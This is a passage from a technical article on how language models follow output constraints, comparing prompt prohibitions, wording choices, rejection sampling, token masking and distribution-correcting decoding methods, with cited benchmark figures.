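*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds a similar gap between internal processing and output. Negating a prompt changed the internal processing of the models it tested, but often not enough to change which answer they ranked highest.

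### Too weak, or counterproductive?

A prohibition can fail by suppressing a word too weakly or by making the word more likely than it would be with no instruction. The second effect is called ironic rebound, after experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear found it harder to avoid the thought.

Most of Rana's evidence supports the claim that prohibitions suppress a word too weakly. In 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out. In another 33%, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less. It raised the probability in the remaining 27% of failures and in 13% of successes, so rebound also occurs. The probability rose in about one prompt in six overall, though some of the increases may be tiny.

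Pressure seems to determine which effect matters more. At high pressure, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average across successes and failures. At pressures below 0.2, it made almost no difference on average, because large increases in 62 failures cancelled out small reductions in 942 successes. A developer who bans a word the model would rarely have used may therefore gain nothing and occasionally cause the model to use it.

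Prohibitions help in a game where the forbidden words come up naturally. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models describe the target words on 194 Italian Taboo cards, each of which also lists five forbidden words. Adding the ban to the prompt raised the share of descriptions that avoided the forbidden words and their related forms from 34% to 91% for Gemma 3 4B and from 25% to 72% for gpt-oss-20b.

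The study most closely associated with rebound, *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence for it than its title suggests. It gave nine open models a topic and an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, then measured the probability of the forbidden word. Overall, text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound, grammatical filler with little meaning produced less, and repetition of the surrounding content produced the least. For Llama 3 8B, the total rebound scores were 2.83, 2.58 and 0.31. But related text produced the highest total in only five of the nine models, and GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound.

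The problem is that Mann and colleagues' baseline includes the same prohibition. It is the word's probability after the prohibition and the longest stretch of other text. A positive score therefore means that the word was likelier soon after the prohibition than much later, which could happen to any word the model has just read, even one that the prompt recommended. They also defined a comparison with a prompt that had no prohibition, which would test for rebound directly, but their rebound scores don't use it.

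They then disabled Llama 3 8B's attention heads, the units within each layer that pick out information from earlier tokens, one at a time. Of the model's more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that most increased the forbidden word's probability were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, while the earliest layers tended to suppress it. Some of the heads that increased it may simply favor recently seen words. These results don't contradict Rana's finding about late layers, because the two studies used different models and measures.

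### Banned topics still influence the text

Even a prohibition that works can change the rest of the text. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write descriptions with or without a ban on one of 17 concepts. A simple classifier could detect a banned concept in the model's internal state much more easily than one the prompt had never mentioned. The signal was generally strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, so the results don't consistently support rebound.

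The descriptions themselves were slightly closer in meaning to a banned concept than to one that the prompt didn't mention, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. This departs from the conditional distribution $g$, which would presumably produce texts that are, if anything, less related to self-harm than those written without the ban.

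Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that explicit mentions of the banned concept fell from 10% without an instruction to zero with a ban. That zero is hard to interpret because their analysis of prohibitions excludes outputs that mention the concept.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning can distract a model from the rules in its prompt, though it also gives the model room to check its answer. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning, scoring only their final answers. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules with reasoning. All of them also did worse on ComplexBench, a benchmark whose rules depend on one another.

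Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 examples to find out why. Reasoning helped with formats, such as valid JSON, and with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when it focused on planning the content and neglected a simple limit, such as a maximum word count. Models also broke rules by adding helpful extras, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

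The models' attention to the rules in the prompt generally fell after reasoning, and it tended to fall more when reasoning had caused a failure. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, especially since attention to the instruction didn't distinguish successes from failures in Rana's experiments.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies: adding corrected examples to the prompt, asking the model to review and revise its answer, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table shows the percentage of IFEval rules that four of the models followed.

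| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

They recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy. But on IFEval, models using it scored higher than they did without reasoning in only three of 13 cases, so turning reasoning off would have been simpler for most of them. Review did better than no reasoning for seven of the 13, though it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench compared with reasoning alone.

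Many of these models had no special training in reasoning. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of fully compliant answers by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules that involve counting or overall structure and fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact local form, where one stray character is a violation. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the drop was only about 2 points, which suggests that much of the harm comes from how reasoning changes the length of the answer.

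Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, and doing so could have exaggerated the pattern. But four Hunyuan models, from a different developer, showed the same split under the same grouping, even though reasoning didn't lower their overall scores. The split only partly matches Li and colleagues' examples, in which reasoning often helped with exact wording and hurt with word limits. Both studies do suggest that extra text in the answer is a common cause of violations.

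Reasoning can make a model much better at avoiding forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues found that in the Taboo game, it raised gpt-oss-20b's share of compliant descriptions from 72% to 97%, and that the remaining violations were all related forms of the forbidden words. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also suggests that reasoning helps. Its method, which adds constraints to link the ones in the prompt, produced 39% fewer violations than ordinary prompting and 27.7% fewer than step-by-step prompting. These figures imply that step-by-step prompting alone reduced violations by roughly 16%.

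Models also often fail to follow prompt constraints on their reasoning, which matters to developers who show users the reasoning as well as the answer. In *ReasonIF* (2025), open models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as its language or length, in fewer than a quarter of cases.

### Should rules say "do" instead of "don't"?

Prohibitions are common in prompts. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that about 31% of prompts in software code contain at least one negative instruction. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex forbid talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

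Prompt-writing advice often recommends stating what the model should do rather than what it shouldn't. This may help, since models can misread negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the advice in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* by phrasing the same rule in different ways. Models had to answer 100 simple questions in exactly N words. The results are averages over 11 models.

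| Wording | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

The plain positive instruction did well, but so did two negative ones. In a follow-up with nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% with the positive wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The worst wording in the table scored 33.8% with these models. Length and the position of the number therefore seem to matter as well as negation.

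A direct "do not" had little effect on compliance in the strongest models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82.3% of the time with the plain positive wording and 78.3% with "Do not use more or fewer", while GPT-5.5 rose from 62.7% to 67.0%. But other changes in wording still affected these models. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% with the "avoid" wording that hurt most models, and only 35.7% with the positive sentence that put the number at the end.

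Other rules gave mixed results. When models had to use a keyword exactly once, average compliance fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the negative versions. For a strict JSON format, "avoid" had the highest average compliance, at 20.6% compared with 13.1%, but this reversal disappears when GPT-4o mini is left out of the average.

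Zhan and colleagues chose rules that have an exact positive equivalent, but a ban on a word usually has none. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Use only general geographic terms", but didn't test this, and the new rule excludes much more than one word. A positive instruction can still help if it gives the model something else to do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), models wrote reasoning for an answer they already had. Telling them not to reveal the answer tied the reasoning more closely to it, while giving them a structure to follow weakened that tie.

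A numerical limit is easier to rephrase as a positive instruction. In the test most similar to essay scoring, answers had to be 8 to 12 words long, and six models complied 89.4% of the time with positive wording, 85.8% with "do not" and 80.6% with "avoid". The difference between positive wording and "do not" could be due to chance. "Give a score from 0 to 10" is therefore a sensible first choice over "Do not give a score above 10", but a developer should try both on the model they plan to use.

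## Can a bound be enforced without distorting the distribution?

Rejection sampling, which redraws from the original model until an output passes the test, enforces a bound and produces exactly the conditional distribution $g$. An output $y$ can be the first to pass after any number of failures $k$, so its probability is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-Z)^k\, a(y)\,b(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z} = g(y).$$

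Rejection sampling creates no point mass at the limit, and it leaves the prompt as it was.

### The cost of drawing again

Rejection sampling takes $1/Z$ draws on average, and it never finishes if $Z$ is zero. The average is 1.25 draws for the essay scores but about 435 for a Gemma-2B text containing "amazing", since only 0.23% of the model's texts had the word. Getting at least one such text with 95% probability takes about 1,300 draws.

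Strict formats can require nearly as many draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate test files for SQLite, a database program. The files had to follow a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines which strings are valid. Only 2 of 500 did, which implies about 250 draws per valid file.

Longer outputs also need more draws, because each token is another chance to break the rule, as Melcer and colleagues point out. Getting a valid 2,000-token answer takes 7.4 draws on average if that chance is one in a thousand per token, and over 500 million if it is one in a hundred.

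For a single number, though, rejection sampling takes little compute and is easy to combine with clamping. Suppose the software allows three draws per essay and clamps the last one if all three fail. All three fail 0.8% of the time, so the share of 10s is 7.0%, compared with 6.25% under $g$ and 25% with clamping alone.

When a score fails, the software has to redraw for the same essay rather than just drop the score. If one essay's scores pass 90% of the time and another's pass 30% of the time, and the software only drops failures, three quarters of the remaining scores will come from the first essay. The temperature also has to be above zero, or the model will mostly repeat the answer that failed.

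### Token masking

Token masking avoids the wasted draws by checking the constraint at every step. The software assigns zero probability to each token that would break the constraint, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. As long as the software can tell which partial outputs can still be completed validly, every finished output meets the constraint on the first try.

Masking can distort the distribution because a token may be allowed now but lead to a continuation the model would rarely have produced. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0s, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. That leaves 17 valid strings, and a model that picks every digit with equal probability should give each of them 1/17. Under masking, both first digits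 are allowed, so half of the generated strings start with 0. All of those must become 00000, which therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

The essay scores have the same problem if the model writes them digit by digit. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.20. Masking then forbids the 2 that would make 12, so all 0.20 goes to 10. The first digit is 2 with probability 0.15, and masking then forbids the 0 that would make 20.

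| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Conditional, $g$ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

The masked distribution is 0.115 nats from $g$, somewhat closer than the clamped one at 0.179, but both give far too many 10s. The distortion from masking depends on how the tokenizer splits the output. If it had a single token for each number, masking would remove 12 and 20 directly and produce $g$ exactly.

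Masking can also make a very unlikely answer likely. In an example from *AdapTrack*, a model completes code that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The function it is most likely to write, matrix_rank, no longer exists in the installed version. Without masking, the valid replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, has a probability of 19.21%, and matrix_power, which does something else, has 0.20%. Under masking, the model still begins with "matrix" about 60% of the time, because some valid names start that way. The mask then blocks "rank" after "matrix_", which raises the probability of matrix_power to 57.70%.

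Rewriting the grammar doesn't reduce the distortion. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars that allow the same strings forbid the same tokens at every step, although one may take much longer to process.

### The exact correction

To get $g$ one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by the chance that the original model would go on to satisfy the constraint after writing it. Call this chance $\Phi$. Then

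$$g(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\Phi(y_{\le t})}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<t})\,\Phi(y_{<t}, v)},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$.

After a first digit of 1, the model writes a valid score a quarter of the time, so that digit's weight is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. After a 2, it does so two thirds of the time, so the weight is 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10. The digits 4, 6 and 8 always lead to valid scores, so their weights stay at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15. Dividing all five weights by their total of 0.80 gives exactly the probabilities in $g$.

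Masking amounts to setting $\Phi$ to 1 for every allowed token. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show that a masked step is exact only when all the allowed tokens have the same $\Phi$. In their tests of Qwen3-8B on small sets of valid JSON strings, the total variation distance between the masked distribution and $g$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The sets were small enough for them to calculate $\Phi$ exactly, and using it removed the distortion.

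### Why no fast method works in general

Kim and colleagues' theorem rules out an efficient next-token model that matches $g$ for every model and constraint. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Suppose a model writes a random formula followed by a random value for each of its variables, and the constraint is that the values make the formula true. Checking a finished output is quick. Under $g$, a formula has positive probability exactly when at least one choice of values satisfies it. If a fast next-token model reproduced $g$, anyone could test whether a formula is satisfiable by multiplying the fast model's probabilities for the formula's tokens and checking whether the product is above zero. That would solve satisfiability quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe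 that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Rejection sampling has no limit on its running time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out an exact correction for a score between 0 and 10.

Nie and colleagues prove that calculating $\Phi$ exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matched brackets. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. The result holds even for a model whose next-token probabilities don't depend on the preceding text.

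Errors in estimating $\Phi$ can distort the distribution most when outputs rarely succeed. If every estimate at a step is within $\delta$ of the truth, and $\bar\Phi$ is the average $\Phi$ under masking, Nie and colleagues bound the total variation distance at that step by $\delta/(\bar\Phi - \delta)$. For an error of 0.01, this bound is about 0.02 when half of the continuations succeed, but it rises to 1, the maximum possible distance, when only 2% do.

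### Learning from failed outputs

According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) were the first to make this kind of correction for grammars, and called the goal grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a valid output. Each time a sample reaches a dead end, ASAp subtracts that dead end's probability from the tokens that led there, so later samples avoid it.

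ASAp eventually approaches $g$, but it can take thousands of samples and can move further from $g$ before it gets closer. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from $g$ than masked samples were.

Melcer and colleagues tested a version that restarts from the beginning after every error. It is equivalent to rejection sampling that never draws the same failure twice, so the outputs it accepts follow $g$. In a toy test with 27 possible strings, four of them valid, it made 3.6 model calls per token returned, compared with 1.7 for masking. Its divergence from $g$ was close to zero, while masking's was 0.177.

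### Markov chain methods

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output and repeatedly propose a replacement, which is also masked and therefore valid. In the simplest version, each proposal is a completely new output. If $m(y)$ is the probability that masking produces $y$, the software replaces $y$ with $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{a(y')/m(y')}{a(y)/m(y)}\right).$$

The ratio $a/m$ is low for outputs that masking produces too often. In the binary example, the ratio is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string. The software therefore always replaces 00000 when the proposal starts with 1, but accepts a proposed change to 00000 only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step, 0.069 after five and 0.059, almost exactly 1/17, after ten.

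Convergence is less neat with real grammars. After ten steps on a set of small programming problems, this version's measured divergence was 5.07 times lower than masking's, compared with 2.11 and 2.42 times lower for two versions that keep the beginning of the output and redraw the rest. These ratios are rough because the measure compares samples with the model's unnormalized probabilities.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested SQLite by giving 100 files from each method to a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs to search for bugs. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches starting from the masked files and 33.7% starting from the best Markov chain files. But of the three Markov chain versions, the one with the best coverage was furthest from $g$, so closeness to $g$ is an imperfect guide to usefulness in this test.

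### Weighting several drafts

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, the method in Lipkin and colleagues' paper, first makes each step faster. It draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method rules it out and draws another. The accepted token has the same distribution as under masking, but the method typically checks two or three tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000. On a pattern-matching task, it was about 50 times faster than full masking.

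Lipkin and colleagues correct the distortion by having the model generate several drafts at once and giving each a weight. At every step, the software multiplies a draft's weight by the share of probability on allowed tokens. It regularly drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the binary example, a draft that starts with 0 has its weight halved at each of the next four steps, to 1/16, while a draft that starts with 1 keeps its full weight. Half of the drafts start with each digit, so 00000 receives 1/17 of the total weight.

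The software hasn't checked every token, so it has to estimate the allowed share. After accepting a token, it keeps drawing until it accepts another, and then uses

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1},$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance and $n$ is the number of tokens it rejected in both rounds. For an essay score that starts with 1, the true share is 0.25. The estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.125 depending on the draws, and it averages exactly 0.25.

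Lipkin and colleagues tested five tasks with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average scores out of 1, which are accuracies except in the molecule task, where the score measures how drug-like the molecule is.

| Task | No constraint | Same distribution as masking | Ten full drafts, failures discarded | Five weighted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
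| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

The weighted drafts took 2.6 to 5 times as long as the faster form of masking. They helped most on goal inference, where the step-by-step check could pass a draft that had no valid ending. On molecules and patterns, the check allowed a beginning only if a valid ending existed, and the weights didn't improve the scores. These scores don't measure distance from $g$, and five drafts only approximate $g$, though the approximation improves with more drafts.

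### Going back after a dead end

*AdapTrack* corrects a single draft by returning to an earlier choice. When it finds that some continuations are forbidden, it recalculates the probability of every token that led to that point. It then keeps each token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise switches to a different token.

In the matrix example, the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55% once the software finds that "rank" is forbidden. The software therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and usually switches to a name such as linalg.matrix_rank. In the binary example, it keeps an initial 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 at the four later steps. The product of these is 2/17. Half of the drafts start with 0, so the final probability of 00000 is 1/17.

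The proof in *AdapTrack* covers only the relative odds of outputs that the software has explored. The paper's backtracking method helped when a model had learned outdated function names. On a synthetic test with a newer version of a library, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose the right function 18.4% of the time with masking and 54.9% with backtracking. On code from real projects, the figures were 35.6% and 49.3%. In the synthetic tests, backtracking needed about 20% more model calls than masking with the older version of the library and about 60% more with the newer one.

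Melcer and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation and goes back only after an actual error. In the test with four valid strings out of 27, this reduced the divergence from 0.177 to 0.052, with 2.1 model calls per token. They also asked Mistral 7B to write about the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". In their example, masking produced "investiging computionl modeles", because the model had already begun words it couldn't finish. Their method produced normal sentences about "intelligent technology".

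### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods do extra work for every output. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, SHIM, once for each grammar to estimate $\Phi$. Masking software already has a parser, which tracks the position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks any partly written word. SHIM uses their current states and the candidate token to predict whether the finished output will be valid.

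SHIM is trained on 1,000 outputs that the language model wrote without any constraint, each labeled valid or invalid as a whole. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by SHIM's estimate and rescales.

Özgü and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for small logical expressions. The table averages their results.

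| Method | Divergence from $g$ | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was faster than plain masking, probably because it steered the model away from beginnings that required long endings. In a smaller timing comparison, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output.

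These divergences are measured from $g$ to each method, the opposite direction from the 0.115 in the essay example. They cover only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples. The comparison could miss an output like matrix_power, which the model almost never writes but masking makes common, so the true distortion may be larger for every method.

The results were less consistent on database queries, where the logistic regression was closer to $g$ than masking on three of four queries and further away on the fourth. SHIM also needs valid outputs in its training data. If only 0.4% of outputs are valid, as in the SQLite task, 1,000 training outputs would contain about four.

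### When enforced grammars help or harm code

For code, it matters at least as much whether the rules match the language. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* tested this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Models had to produce a file that exactly matched a reference with no constraint, with the complete grammar, and with a grammar that forbade the optional space before an equals sign.

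| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, since about 40% of the files it wrote without constraints contained errors. The 80B model rarely made syntax mistakes and gained nothing. Banning one harmless space almost destroyed the 80B model's performance, mainly because 97% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Banning comments did no such damage, so the effect seems to depend on how often the model would have used the forbidden feature.

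The same paper found that type checking during generation mostly hurt models' performance on TypeScript programming problems. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The checker didn't support some valid features, such as calling a function before defining it. In one case, a model was about to call a helper named isPalindrome that it would have defined later. The checker blocked the name partway through, so the model called the built-in function isNaN instead. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

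Even perfect sampling from $g$ would exclude programs that the checker wrongly rejects, but it would choose better among the rest. *AdapTrack* makes it possible to separate the checker's errors from the distortion caused by masking, because it used a version of the same type checker. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% of the problems without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with backtracking, so masking caused the loss there. On a second benchmark, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% without a constraint, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with backtracking. Backtracking recovered about half of that loss, and the checker's gaps probably explain much of the remainder.

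Another option is to train the model to suit the rules. After such training, Qwen 2.5 32B's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's probabilities as a training signal, rewarding valid outputs that were likely given the input and from which the model could reconstruct the input. This improved results by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks that didn't involve code, such as labeling names in a text. Training like this deliberately changes the distribution, so better answers don't show that the new distribution is close to the original $g$.

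### A prompt followed by a check

Many developers can't see token probabilities, but anyone can put the limit in the prompt, check the output and draw again if it fails. If the check is correct, every returned output obeys the limit. The returned outputs follow $g'$, the prompted model's distribution conditional on obeying the limit, and each takes $1/Z'$ draws on average. With the invented figures used earlier for a prompted model, the average falls from 1.25 draws to 1.04, but more than half of the scores are 8s.

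A developer with access to the probabilities under both prompts can remove that shift by accepting each valid output $y$ with probability $a(y)/(M\,a'(y))$, where $M$ is the largest value of $a(y)/a'(y)$ among valid outputs. In the example, the software always accepts a 2, 4 or 6, accepts an 8 one time in six and a 10 half the time. The accepted outputs then follow $g$ exactly. But the software accepts only 48% of draws, so it needs 2.1 draws on average, more than it would need without the limit in the prompt.

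In general, the expected number of draws per accepted text is $M/Z$, so the prompt saves draws only if it makes every valid output more likely. If a prompt made every text containing "amazing" at least 50 times as likely, the expected number would fall from 435 to about 9. Real prompts favor some valid texts over others, and $M$ is usually unknown for long outputs. GUARD avoids these problems through training, and needed about 2.4 draws per accepted text containing "amazing".

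A prompt also makes masking less harmful in one sense, because there are fewer violations to block. Masking the prompted model's scores gives a distribution only 0.010 nats from $g'$, but masking does not reduce the distance between $g'$ and $g$.

### The limits of output checks

The guarantee a filter provides depends on how accurately it detects violations. Suppose the filter is a judge like the one Canaverde and colleagues chose, which caught 98.8% of violations and passed 88.3% of compliant answers. If half of the original answers comply, about 1.3% of the accepted ones will be violations. If only 5% comply, that share rises to about 20%, because the judge misses the same fraction of a larger number of violations. Using a prompt to make more of the original answers comply therefore reduces both the share of violations in the filtered output and the number of answers that must be generated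 for each one accepted.

For some policies, no program can check every output correctly. A perfect guard, which always finishes and passes exactly the outputs that comply, can exist only for policies that an algorithm can decide. A guard can check that a score is at most 10 with one comparison, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

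A fixed maximum length allows only finitely many outputs, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for each. Nobody could build that table for essays or programs of ordinary length. Developers instead use a stricter rule they can check, such as accepting a program only if it finishes within ten seconds. Rejection sampling then gives the exact conditional distribution for that rule. This distribution excludes every program that would have stopped after more than ten seconds.
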